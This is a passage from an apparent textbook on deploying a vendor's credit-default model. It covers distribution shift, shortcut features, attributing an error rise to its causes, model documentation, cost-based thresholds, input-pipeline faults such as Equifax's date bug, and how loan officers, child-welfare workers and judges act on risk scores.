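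Data scientists can also improve the model by using the same weights to fit it. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, trained models to predict from US census records whether people had jobs. When the training data contained too many people aged 25 or under, the model was right for 69% of the general population. Refitting it on weighted data raised its accuracy to 80%. When the training data contained nobody over 25, weighting couldn't help, but fitting a new model on people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%.

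### When the base rate changes

Under label shift, the model's scores are wrong in a predictable way. Suppose the base rate rises from 5% to 10%. The correction works on odds, which are the probability of default divided by the probability of no default:

new odds = old odds × (new base rate / old base rate) × (1 − old base rate) / (1 − new base rate)

An applicant whom the model correctly scored at 20% under the old conditions had odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Under the new conditions, the odds for such an applicant are 0.25 × (0.10 / 0.05) × (0.95 / 0.90) = 0.53, a probability of about 35%. If the bank doesn't adjust the scores or the threshold, it will approve people with a risk of up to 35% while believing its limit is 20%. To keep the real limit at 20%, it would have to flag everyone the old model scores above about 11%. The bank can't detect the problem from the AUROC, because the order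 of the applicants doesn't change.

The bank can estimate the new base rate before any outcomes arrive. Suppose the model flags 60% of future defaulters and 10% of everyone else. With a base rate of 5%, it flags 0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 10% = 12.5% of applicants. If that share rises to 15%, the base rate that fits is (15 − 10) / (60 − 10) = 10%. This calculation is valid only if the rise came from label shift. An influx of self-employed applicants could also raise the share to 15%, and the bank can't tell from the flags which of the two happened.

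### When the same features mean a different risk

Neither correction works under concept shift. Suppose that 80% of the borrowers in the vendor's data are salaried and 20% are self-employed, and that 4% of the salaried and 9% of the self-employed default, giving a base rate of 5%. A slump in the building trade then raises the default rate among the self-employed to 34%, while the salaried rate and the mix of applicants stay the same. The base rate is now 10%, as in the previous example.

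Importance weighting changes nothing, because the mix is the same and every weight is 1. The base rate estimated from flags doesn't change either, because the model scores the same kinds of people and flags as many as before. If the bank learned from another source that the base rate had doubled and applied the odds formula, the salaried score would rise from 4% to 8%, twice the true risk, and the self-employed score from 9% to 17%, half the true risk. Because 17% is still below its 20% threshold, the bank would keep lending to self-employed applicants, a third of whom will default.

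The application forms that arrive during the slump are the same ones that would have arrived without it, so anything the bank calculates from them has the same value in both cases. Unlabelled data therefore can't rule out concept shift, and neither can drift alarms that monitor only the incoming applications. To check for it, the bank needs outcomes, which take a year to arrive.

This matters for lending because concept shift seems to be common in tables of facts about people. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) contrasts such tables with image collections, where covariate shift dominates, and suggests that missing variables explain the difference. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation* (2024) gives the same explanation and adds that the training data may then provide little information about the place where people use the model.

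A missing variable can cause concept shift even if nobody's behaviour changes. Suppose that in every region, 5% of self-employed borrowers with savings default, as do 25% of those without. The vendor's table has no column for savings. If 75% of self-employed borrowers in the vendor's region have savings, their default rate is 0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 25% = 10%. If only 25% have savings in the bank's region, the rate there is 20%. This difference is concept shift for a model without the savings column, but it would be covariate shift, which weighting can handle, if the column were included.

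Cai and colleagues constructed a case like this by leaving education out of their census data. A model trained in West Virginia was 70% accurate there but only 61% accurate in Maryland, where people tend to have more education. When they added the education column and refitted the model, still using only West Virginian data, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. Collecting an extra column is often cheaper than collecting a new set of labels, but analysts first have to guess which column is missing.

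### Shortcut features

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data for a reason that has little to do with the outcome. It can be available for every new case, unlike the reminder letters in the vendor's table, and still be useless, because its link with the outcome holds only in the setting the training data came from.

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. The pneumonia label was positive for 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, but for only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A model trained on X-rays from both sites had an AUROC of 0.931 on held-out images from those sites and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

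The model owed much of its score of 0.931 to recognising the hospital. Ranking patients only by hospital scored 0.861 on the same test. A second model, trained to identify the hospital, was correct for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left and right, but most other regions of the image also indicated the hospital.

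Zech and colleagues then tested the explanation by selecting patients for training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. Each set had 10,000 patients from each hospital, and 5% of the patients overall had pneumonia.

| Pneumonia in the training set | AUROC on the same two hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
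| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The uneven data made the model look far better in the internal test and probably worse in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that collection contained only 39 cases of pneumonia. The hospitals also labelled images differently. Mount Sinai counted an image as pneumonia even when a radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility.

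Removing a shortcut from the data is difficult. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026) examined scanners that build images from the sound tissue gives off when laser light hits it. The scanners were all the same model, but each left its own pattern of noise. After the researchers had corrected the images and removed most of the visible differences, a classifier could still identify the device perfectly. When device and disease were correlated in the training data, the disease model did well only on test data with a similar or stronger correlation. Balancing the patients across devices removed that correlation and made the model's results stable, so it worked better than correcting the images.

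External tests miss shortcuts that exist everywhere. Zech and colleagues mention collapsed lungs, which doctors treat by inserting a chest drain. A model that detects drains would do well at almost any hospital but could miss the untreated patients who need a diagnosis. *SHORTKIT-ML*, which describes software for detecting shortcuts, lists rulers and the model of scanner among other known examples. Another check is to hide the part of the image that matters and see whether the model still predicts well. *Mask of Truth* reports that masking gave strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays, but accuracy under masking showed no sign of them in a model for glaucoma, an eye disease.

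A loan table can contain shortcuts too. Suppose the vendor pooled records from several lenders, and one lender with many defaults rounded incomes to the nearest hundred. The model may then predict higher risk for applicants with round incomes. The vendor can check for this by holding out each lender in turn, fitting the model on the others and testing it on the held-out records.

### Dividing a drop among its causes

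Once the bank has some outcomes, it can estimate how much of the extra error comes from a changed mix of applicants and how much from changed risks. Cai and colleagues do this by comparing old and new cases on a shared population of the kinds of people reasonably common in both datasets.

Suppose the bank's error is 17% instead of 14%, because the model is wrong for 25% of the bank's self-employed applicants rather than 20%. Cai and colleagues construct a shared population in which each kind of applicant has a share proportional to pq / (p + q), where p and q are its shares in the two datasets. Here, that population is 64% salaried and 36% self-employed. The model's error on it would be 10.4% with the vendor's error rates and 12.2% with the bank's. The error therefore rises from 8% on the vendor's data to 10.4%, then 12.2%, and finally 17% on the bank's data.

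| Part of the increase | Points | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| More of the hard cases that the vendor's data also contain | 2.4 | Refit with weights |
| Different error for the same kind of applicant | 1.8 | Collect new labels or add a missing feature |
| Cases common at the bank but rarer in the vendor's data | 4.8 | Collect more such cases |

The figures depend on the shared population. At the bank, the model's worse performance on the self-employed accounts for 0.6 × 5 = 3 points of the loss, but the method attributes only 1.8 points to it because the shared population has fewer self-employed people. Cai and colleagues concede that the way the method divides the loss due to the mix into two parts is somewhat arbitrary. In tests on census data, where they had created the shifts themselves and so knew the right answer, the method attributed the loss to the right type of shift. The method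 needs labels from the bank, although fewer than training a new model would.

Zhang and colleagues aim for a finer division by treating the data as the product of several mechanisms, each of which produces one variable from the variables that influence it. For example, age might influence blood pressure, and both might influence the risk of death. They use weighting to estimate what the error would be if only some mechanisms had changed, then calculate each mechanism's Shapley value from the results.

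The method needs a causal graph, which is a diagram of which variables influence which. The data alone often can't provide one. In one example, a rise in the average of a feature changes the label, and in another, a rise in the label changes the feature. The same model's error changes by exactly the same amount in both, but the cause is different. The method also assumes that the researchers have measured every variable in the graph, that the mechanisms change independently, and that the old data contain every kind of case found in the new data.

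Zhang and colleagues tested their method on three datasets with known shifts and two with real ones. In one of the real cases, they trained a model on intensive-care patients in the Midwest, after removing some of the older ones from the data, and applied it in the South. The method attributed 29.5% of the rise in error to age. When they added older Midwestern patients and retrained the model, the gap between the regions shrank by 36.6%. This supports the finding about age, although they had created part of the age difference themselves, and the correct attribution for the rest of the gap is unknown.

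Other applications have been less precise. In *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to models that outline brain lesions, using 53 patients from four centres and seven experts who had drawn the lesions by hand. Differences in drawing accounted for a loss of 7.4 points (± 8.9) when the expert changed between training and use, and differences in the images accounted for a loss of 6.5 points (± 9.1) when the centre changed. The averages are in the expected direction, but they are too imprecise for a hospital to safely base a purchase on them.

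A bank can investigate why its model is approving fewer people before it has any outcomes. In *SHAPSHIFT*, Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues at J.P. Morgan (2026) present a method that divides a change in the average prediction among changes in subgroups, such as the share of employed applicants who earn less than $50,000. They tested it on hundreds of shifts in US census data. The method explains only the predictions, so it needs no labels but can't show whether the new predictions are right.

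The bank may also want to know whether a model refitted on recent applicants would still work well for its earlier customers. *TRACE* (Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper limit on how much the error for those earlier customers could change, whether it rises or falls, assuming pure covariate shift.

### When the data pipeline breaks

These methods assume that the recorded features are correct. Suppose the bank's software looks up each applicant's employer in another database, and one week the lookup fails for half of the salaried applicants, so the system records them as self-employed. The recorded mix changes from 80/20 to 40/60, and importance weighting gives an estimated error of 14%, as if the bank had acquired new customers. But the applicants haven't changed, and the bank needs to repair the lookup rather than retrain the model.

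Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) show how much this confusion matters in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*. Their example is a music service that predicts which users will cancel. Low recorded activity can mean people are listening less, which makes them more likely to cancel. It can also mean the software failed to match users to their listening records and filled in zeros. They simulated both cases and, without using current labels, estimated the model's F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. The table shows the average error of each estimate.

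| What had changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users were less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Records failed to match | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting assumes that the people changed, while this use of optimal transport assumes that only how their data were recorded changed. Each method worked well when its assumption was true. When both had changed, doing nothing, which for the bank would mean reusing the old test result, was more accurate than either method.

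Leest and colleagues propose reproducing both changes on old cases whose outcomes are known. In the loan example, the bank would log every failed lookup, find that half of salaried applicants were affected, and blank out the employer for the same share of its old salaried cases. It would then weight the old cases to match the current applicants, using only columns the fault hadn't affected, and run the model on them. Repeating the test with the lookup restored would show how much the repair would improve the model's results.

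They tried this on twelve public datasets from *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) and on data about cancelled subscriptions, trip times and loan defaults. The combined method generally gave the best estimates. For the loan models with missing values, its AUROC estimates were off by 1.15 points on average, compared with 2.12 for importance weighting and 2.80 for assuming no change. However, assuming no change gave slightly better estimates of the same loan models' F1 score.

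The number of users a fault affected was a poor guide to its importance. In a simulation of twelve weeks at the music service, a failed match with user profiles affected many users in week 6, but fixing it would have helped little. A faulty table of payment types mattered more. Restoring some out-of-date activity records in week 12 would have lowered the F1 score.

All the faults were simulated, and in the main tests the researchers assumed that engineers had identified every one. Estimates became less accurate when some faults went unidentified. The method also can't detect concept shift unless the unaffected columns reflect it. In week 8 of the simulation, the model's performance fell sharply as cancellations nearly doubled, but the estimate didn't show the drop.

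### Training for robustness

Instead of waiting for a drop, a vendor can try to fit a model that copes with a range of shifts. Ordinary fitting minimises the average loss on the training data. Distributionally robust optimisation minimises the worst average loss over a set of distributions that the vendor thinks the model might meet:

choose the model that minimises [the largest average loss over all Q in the set]

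In a common version, the set contains every possible mix of known groups. The worst mix consists entirely of the group with the highest loss, so the fitting procedure concentrates on that group. Suppose this lowers the error for the self-employed from 20% to 14% but raises it for the salaried from 5% to 7%. The overall error the vendor would report for its 80/20 mix rises from 8% to 8.4%, but the error for the bank's 40/60 mix falls from 14% to 11.2%.

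Some theory supports this. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) derives upper limits on error after a shift and finds that the terms due to the shift are more favourable for robust methods than for ordinary fitting. A better upper limit doesn't guarantee a lower error in any particular case.

*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) studies TabPFN, a model pretrained on many artificial tables. TabPFN predicts a new case by comparing it with labelled examples from the user's table. In a simulation where two large groups made up 90% of the examples, its accuracy averaged about 66% across groups but only about 31% for the worst group. TabPFN based its predictions for cases from the small groups mostly on examples from other groups.

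Kim and colleagues adjusted how TabPFN weighs the examples, changing only 0.016% of its parameters. They estimated the groups by clustering similar cases. In the simulation, when TabPFN made predictions for cases in the small group, the typical weight it gave to examples from that group rose from 23% to 56%. On five benchmarks of real tables, the method substantially raised the average accuracy for the worst group and kept the average across groups competitive. It also beat the other robust methods they tried that don't use group labels, and it improved four similar pretrained models.

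These benchmarks test changes in the proportions of groups that are already in the training data. Robust methods have done less well on other shifts. Cai and colleagues studied satellite photographs, with training images from before 2013 and test images from 2016 onwards. Earlier work had found that special training methods gave no meaningful advantage over ordinary fitting on this task. One such method, which makes the model's internal features look the same for old and new images, reduced the loss due to unfamiliar images. But the relationship between features and labels then differed more between the two periods, and overall accuracy was no better.

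Group-based robustness training would fail in the building slump for a similar reason. In the vendor's old loans, 9% of self-employed borrowers default. Giving this group more weight does not change that rate, so it cannot prepare the model for a rate of 34%. The vendor would need loans from an earlier slump, or a feature such as the borrower's trade that distinguishes builders from other self-employed people.

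## Handing the model from its builders to its users

The bank can adjust for many of the differences between the vendor's borrowers and its own applicants, but only if it knows about them. For example, the bank can't tell from the scores that the vendor's records cover only years without a recession, so the vendor has to disclose this.

| What the vendor should hand over | In the loan example | Mistake it helps to prevent |
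|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Helping officers decide on personal loans of up to $20,000 | Using the score to set interest rates |
| Excluded uses | Business loans; customers already behind on payments | Scoring a shop owner's business loan because the software allows it |
| Training population | Approved borrowers only, 20% self-employed, from one region, in years without a recession | Expecting the brochure's 7% error with a very different mix of applicants |
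| Test results by subgroup | Error, missed defaults and calibration for salaried and self-employed people, with the number of defaults behind each figure | Relying on a good average that hides a bad result |
| Input definitions | "Income" means yearly income before tax, in dollars, on the day of the application | Sending the model monthly income |
| Version | Version number, date of fitting, and threshold used in the test | Testing one version and installing another |
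| Known limits | The label counts seasonal late payers as defaulters | Treating every high score as a likely loss |

### Model cards and datasheets

Two standard documents cover most of this list. A model card describes a model, its training and test data, and its performance. A datasheet describes a dataset, including why and how its creators collected it. *AID-RT*, which proposes a model card for radiotherapy, traces the original model card to Google and the original datasheet to Microsoft, both in 2018.

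A useful entry is specific enough to rule out some uses of the model. *SMART*, a template for clinical models, includes an example card for a model that predicts flare-ups of chronic lung disease. The card restricts the model to hospital outpatients aged 40 or over with a confirmed diagnosis and gives the exact diagnosis code.

Most documents fall well short of this. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) scored 39 factsheets that vendors had filled in for AI systems sold to US local governments. The factsheets did best on intended use, where 16 earned the top mark. On training data, 22 got the lowest mark, for answers such as "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one reported no performance results, and 18 of those named a performance measure without giving a number.

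These vendors sold to organisations, as the bank's vendor does, so this is probably the most relevant evidence. In interviews, vendors described the factsheet partly as advertising. They also worried that competitors would read any technical details, because the factsheets are mostly public. A bank can ease that worry by asking for the details under a confidentiality agreement. But some vendors had built their product on another company's model and didn't know what data had gone into it, so they couldn't give a bank that information even under an agreement.

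Documentation is also thin on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, ran a program on the pages of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. On average, the program could complete only 19.5% of the model-card section of its report, though it may have missed facts written in ordinary prose. Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025), in *Model Hubs and Beyond*, had people read the cards of 500 popular models that judge whether a text is positive or negative. About 99% of the cards listed no out-of-scope uses and 96% listed no limitations. For 23% of the models, the outputs were numbered labels with no indication of which number meant "positive".

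Model cards look better in other samples. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that roughly 60% of 100 cards listed out-of-scope uses, and *Learning From the Best* (2026) found that 12 of 18 cards for popular models had sections on intended use, limits, risks or misuse. Much of the difference probably comes from which models the researchers picked. According to *AdaQE-CG* (2026), datasheets seem more complete than model cards, but they also include little about limits.

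Medical research gives some idea of how well builders document inputs. *Machine learning applications in predicting pharmacological treatment outcomes and responses* reviewed 30 cancer studies and found that 93% clearly defined their predictors but only 47% explained how to calculate the prediction. *Prediction Models for Postoperative Delirium Among Cancer Patients* found that researchers often gave only a partial account of how they handled missing data. An engineer who has to rebuild the calculation in a hospital's or bank's own software needs to know both how to calculate the prediction and how missing data was handled.

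There is less evidence on whether readers act on the documentation they are given. For *What's documented in AI?* (2024), researchers wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Weekly downloads of those models rose by 29% (confidence interval 11% to 47%), while downloads of a control group didn't change significantly. People apparently notice a card when they choose a model, but downloads don't measure whether they then avoid the uses it excludes. A complete card is also a poor sign of a good model. In the study by Kadasi and colleagues, a card's completeness correlated at 0.62 with the model's download rank, but at most 0.23 with its performance.

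The people who act on the scores may never read the card. In interviews for *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, participants warned that clinicians may ignore or misunderstand information that is hard to find or badly structured, and preferred to have it inside the software. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI* adds that clinicians lack the time, training and information from manufacturers to check a model themselves. A loan officer with a queue of applicants is also unlikely to open a long PDF, so the bank can build the most important limits into its software, for example by showing no score for a business loan.

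Documents can also contradict each other. Kalinowski and colleagues found that teams most often record a project's requirements in notebooks, files that mix code with notes. In *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), most developers who had to correct documentation changed the model card but not the notebook. A bank that receives both should ask which version of the model each one describes.

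### Who should set the threshold

A vendor can report how many defaulters its model catches at each threshold, but the vendor can't know which threshold suits the bank, because that depends on what mistakes cost the bank.

Let *p* be the probability that an applicant will default. A false alarm means refusing somebody who would have repaid, and it costs the bank *F*, the profit it would have made. A miss means lending to somebody who defaults, and it costs *M*. Correct calls cost nothing. If the bank flags and refuses the applicant, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. If it lends, the expected cost is *p* × *M*. Refusing is cheaper when

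(1 − *p*) × *F* < *p* × *M*, which rearranges to *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

With costs of 1 and 4, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 4) = 20%. The costs, and therefore the threshold, can differ between loans. If a loan would earn $500 and a default would lose $2,000, the threshold is 20%, but if the loan would earn $1,000 with the same possible loss, it is 33%. If a flag only prompts an officer to look more closely, a false alarm takes up little more than the officer's time, so the threshold should be lower.

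The bank should therefore set the threshold, and its lending managers are better placed to do so than its data scientists or the vendor's. They should write down the costs they used so that others can challenge them. A wrongly refused applicant's loss is easy to leave out because it never appears in the bank's accounts. If the bank counts that loss as equal to its own lost profit, *F* doubles and the threshold rises to 2 / (2 + 4) = 33%.

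Suppose the vendor delivers the model with its threshold set at 50%, which would be right if both mistakes cost the same. Of 1,000 applicants, 600 have a 5% risk of default, 200 have a 15% risk, 150 have 30% and 50 have 60%. The table compares several settings, using the bank's real costs of 1 and 4.

| Threshold and scores | Applicants refused | Defaults among those approved | Good applicants refused | Total cost |
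|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, correct scores | 200 | 60 | 125 | 365 |
| 50%, correct scores | 50 | 105 | 20 | 440 |
| 10%, correct scores | 400 | 30 | 295 | 415 |
| 20%, scores half the real risk | 50 | 105 | 20 | 440 |
| 20%, scores one and a half times the real risk | 400 | 30 | 295 | 415 |

Approving everybody would cost 540, so the model saves the bank 175 at the right threshold but only 100 at the vendor's default of 50%.

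Miscalibrated scores can do the same damage as a badly chosen threshold. If the scores are half the real risk, the bank refuses the same 50 people as it would with the 50% default. The bank could compensate by lowering the threshold to 10%, but officers would still see "15%" beside applicants with a 30% risk. It is therefore better to have the vendor rescale the scores.

### When live inputs differ from training inputs

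Even a well-calibrated model gives wrong scores if the bank's software prepares the inputs differently from the vendor's. *From Models to Systems*, a textbook chapter, argues that key challenges in building products that use models arise where the model interacts with the rest of the software. Data scientists often fit a model with experimental code, and engineers then connect it to systems that store the same facts in another form.

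| Fault | In the vendor's training data | In the bank's live system | How it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed units | Yearly income | Monthly income | Everyone looks twelve times poorer |
| Late-arriving field | Complete record of debts | The credit bureau's reply arrives after scoring | Many more blanks than in training |
| Different code for one feature | Counts open credit cards | Counts closed cards too | Small errors for some applicants |
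| Missing values filled differently | Typical income of $40,000 | Zero | Very high scores for people with no recorded income |

The last fault can easily change a decision. Suppose that in the vendor's model each extra $1,000 of income multiplies the odds of default by 0.97. Replacing $40,000 with zero then multiplies the odds by about 3.4. If an applicant's income field is blank, a default risk that the vendor's code would have scored at 10% becomes 27%, and the bank recommends refusal.

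The two systems can also produce different results when they join records from different sources. Paleyes and colleagues describe Firebird, a system that helps Atlanta's fire department choose buildings to inspect. Its developers combined 12 datasets and had to reconcile different formats and spellings of the same address. If a live system skipped one of those corrections, a building with a history of fires could appear to have none.

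These faults widen the shift gap. The bank's trial on past loans won't reveal them if the vendor prepared the records for those loans with its own code.

### A wrong date at Equifax

Equifax, a US credit bureau, sells lenders credit scores and the facts behind them, which it calls attributes. On March 17, 2022, it changed the code on a server that calculates scores. According to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2025), the server then calculated certain date-based attributes, such as whether a person had ever been 60 days late on a credit card, from a fixed date instead of the current one. Equifax then applied scoring models such as FICO's to the incorrect attributes. Because Equifax also sold incorrect attributes, some lenders may have got wrong scores from other companies' models.

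A fixed date can raise or lower a score. Suppose a model counts missed payments in the past two years, but the server's date is fixed at a day six months ago. A payment missed 28 months ago still counts against the borrower, while one missed last month doesn't count.

The CFPB reports that more than 600,000 people received scores at least 10 points too low, and that 139,000 saw a drop of 25 points or more. Equifax said that fewer than 300,000 people had scores that shifted by at least 25 points, a count that presumably includes increases. KSL NewsRadio's *Equifax issued wrong credit scores for millions of consumers* reports that Equifax had told the housing finance company Freddie Mac that about 12% of scores released in the period might be wrong. Equifax thought only a small number of people might have received a different lending decision, while the CFPB wrote that thousands may have got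 worse terms, and these could both be true.

The fault lasted about three weeks. Equifax (2022) dates the repair to April 6, while the CFPB dates it to April 8. The CFPB found that Equifax had put "test code" on a live scoring server. Equifax agreed to the CFPB's order without admitting or denying most of the findings.

### Replaying known cases

The bank can catch many input faults by running known cases through its live system. The vendor supplies the raw records of a few hundred past applications, with the features and scores its code produced from them. The bank runs the raw records through the live system and compares every feature as well as the final score, because errors in two features can cancel out in the score.

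If a fault affects 12% of cases, 50 randomly chosen applications will include at least one affected case 99.8% of the time. For a fault that affects 1% of cases, the bank needs about 300 applications to have a 95% chance of including an affected one. It should also add unusual cases, such as joint applications and applications from people with no recorded income.

An ordinary replay could still miss a fault like Equifax's. To reproduce old features, testers have to give the software the original application date, so they may not notice if the live system uses the wrong one. The bank should score the same record on two dates and check that the time-based features change as they should. Before changing the code later, it should run the old and new versions on the same applicants and investigate any differences. Equifax made this kind of comparison when it analyzed the score shifts, but only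 after it had sold the scores.

Some bad inputs will get through anyway, so the live system needs a fallback. *From Models to Systems* recommends treating a model as a component that will sometimes fail. Its example is a smart toaster with a separate rule that limits the toasting time, whatever the model predicts. Similarly, when income is blank or implausibly low, the bank could withhold the score and send the application to an officer.

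### An acceptance checklist

Deployers often skip such checks. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites survey results in which 71% of hospitals that had adopted AI assessed its accuracy and 57% assessed it for bias. For the loan model, the bank can do most of the work itself but needs the vendor's help with some checks.

| Check before going live | Who can perform it |
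|---|---|
| The bank's loans and applicants fit the intended use and training population | Bank, using the vendor's documents |
| The model works acceptably for each large subgroup | Bank, on its own past loans |
| Predicted and actual default rates agree near the threshold | Bank, on its own past loans |
| The threshold follows from written costs | Bank's lending managers |
| Each input has the same meaning, unit and timing in both systems | Vendor's data scientists and bank's engineers together |
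| Replayed cases produce the same features and scores | Bank, with reference cases from the vendor |
| Time-based features change with the date, and implausible inputs go to an officer | Bank's engineers, with vendor access if the vendor runs the scoring software |
| The installed version is the one the bank tested | Bank if it holds the model file; otherwise the vendor |
| Officers can find the excluded uses and explain what a score means | Loan officers, in a practice session |

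## Acting on the model's output

Once the model is in use, a loan officer sees a score beside each application and decides what to do with it. The officers lowered the error from 17% to 15% in the error sum, but they can also add error in five main ways.

| What the officer does | In the loan example | How it would show in the bank's records |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a wrong score | Refuses a reliable applicant because the software turned a blank income into zero | Officers follow scores that later prove wrong as often as correct ones |
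| Overrides a right score | Approves a flagged applicant on a hunch | Applicants approved against the recommendation default at least as often as their scores predicted |
| Misreads the score | Takes "25%" to mean that the bank will lose a quarter of the loan | Written reasons misstate the score, or officers treat 22% and 60% alike |
| Uses the score for another purpose | Sets the interest rate with it | Rates rise with the score, or officers look up scores for people who haven't applied for a personal loan |
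| Ignores frequent flags | Clicks through the warning | Time spent per flag falls as flags increase, and officers dismiss high and low scores equally often |

The first fault often results from automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system and check its output less. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) distinguishes two forms. People make commission errors when they follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, and omission errors when they fail to act because the system gave no alert. For example, an officer makes an omission error if they approve a bad loan without reading the file because the system didn't flag it.

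The bank can't tell from its ordinary records whether an officer who follows 95% of the model's recommendations is deferring to the model or reaching the same decisions independently. To find out, it could hide the score for a sample of applications until the officer has entered a provisional decision, then measure how often the officer changes that decision after seeing the score.

Green's paper also includes examples of misreading and misuse. Police in London judged three times as many matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct as actually were. Police in Detroit arrested a man solely because of a match that was clearly wrong. Police can use a match to decide whom to investigate, but the Detroit police used it as proof of identity.

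Officers may ignore flags simply because they lack time. Suppose they can properly investigate 150 of every 1,000 applications. In the earlier threshold example, a 20% threshold flags 200 applicants, 75 of whom would default. If officers pick 150 of those flags at random, they reach about 56 defaulters. A 10% threshold flags 400 applicants, including 105 who would default, but 150 random picks reach only about 39 of them. Sorting the flags by score would prevent this loss, but officers can't do that if the screen shows every flag the same way.

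### How accurate overrides must be

Suppose the model's calls are wrong for 17 of every 100 applicants, measured against the true outcome, and officers override 10 calls. Because each call is either yes or no, an override corrects a wrong call or spoils a right one. If a share *a* of the overrides correct wrong calls, then

final error = 17% + 10% × (1 − 2*a*).

| Share of overrides that correct a wrong call | Calls corrected, per 100 | Calls spoiled, per 100 | Final error |
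|---|---|---|---|
| 17% (overrides chosen at random) | 1.7 | 8.3 | 23.6% |
| 40% | 4 | 6 | 19% |
| 50% | 5 | 5 | 17% |
| 60% | 6 | 4 | 15% |
| 80% | 8 | 2 | 11% |

Officers reduce the error only if more than half of their overrides are right. That threshold is the same for any model, but it is harder to reach with a better one. When the model misclassifies 17% of applicants, officers can break even only by finding a group in which its mistakes are about three times as common as usual. If it misclassified only 5%, mistakes in that group would have to be ten times as common as usual.

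This calculation counts both kinds of mistake equally, whereas the bank's 20% threshold is based on a default costing four times as much as refusing a loan that would have been repaid. An officer who approves flagged applicants saves the bank money only if more than 80% of them repay. Refusing unflagged applicants saves money if more than 20% of them would have defaulted.

The share of wrong decisions can fall while the bank loses money. Of the 200 applicants above the 20% threshold, 125 would repay. If officers approved 80 of the 200 at random, about 50 would repay and 30 would default. The share of wrong decisions would fall by two percentage points, but the bank would earn the profit of 50 good loans and lose as much as 120 good loans earn. A bank that rewards officers for a low error rate could therefore encourage them to approve risky loans.

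The bank can check only the overrides that led to a loan, because refused applicants have no repayment outcomes. Even when the bank knows the outcomes of 100 overrides by one officer, chance can move the officer's measured accuracy by about 10 percentage points either way, so the bank can barely distinguish 60% accuracy from 50%.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

Researchers can rarely observe how staff respond to wrong scores in real use, because nobody would deliberately give them wrong scores about children at risk. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault gave wrong scores to the hotline workers who decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) analysed how the workers responded.

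From August 2016, child welfare workers saw a score from 1 to 20 based on county records. If the predicted risk of a child's removal from home was high enough, the system labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker who didn't want to investigate it needed a supervisor's approval. A fault made some database queries return zero, so some scores were wrong, though usually slightly. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions on 11,802 reports.

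The workers did use the tool. The overall share of reports they investigated stayed at about 45% after its introduction, but the share rose from 58% to 71% among cases whose correct score would have made investigation mandatory. They also overrode the tool more often when it was wrong. They investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, but 57% of those that had the label only because of the fault.

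Call workers compensated better when the displayed score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the rest. Of the cases investigated, social workers accepted more than half of the underestimated ones for services, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests that the call workers had recognised real need. When the displayed score was too high, they compensated clearly only in the highest range.

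De-Arteaga and colleagues offer two likely reasons. The workers could still open the original records, which had the correct information, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The study can't test either explanation, because it looked back at one county's records. If both matter, loan officers who can see an applicant's payslip should catch an income wrongly recorded as zero more often than those who see only the model's inputs, and officers hired after the lender adopted the model may catch it less often.

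### How judges used risk scores

Courts have longer records of people using scores. The earlier simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues suggested that ranking defendants by risk could reduce crime by up to 24% without jailing more people before trial. The effects have been much smaller when judges have actually been given risk scores.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) studies Virginia's use of risk scores in sentencing, which began in the early 2000s. For nonviolent offenders, the state wanted to keep more low-risk people out of jail and prison. The paper compares defendants whose scores fell just on either side of the cut-off for recommending an alternative to jail. Those who narrowly received the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The scores therefore influenced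 judges, but judges diverted fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion.

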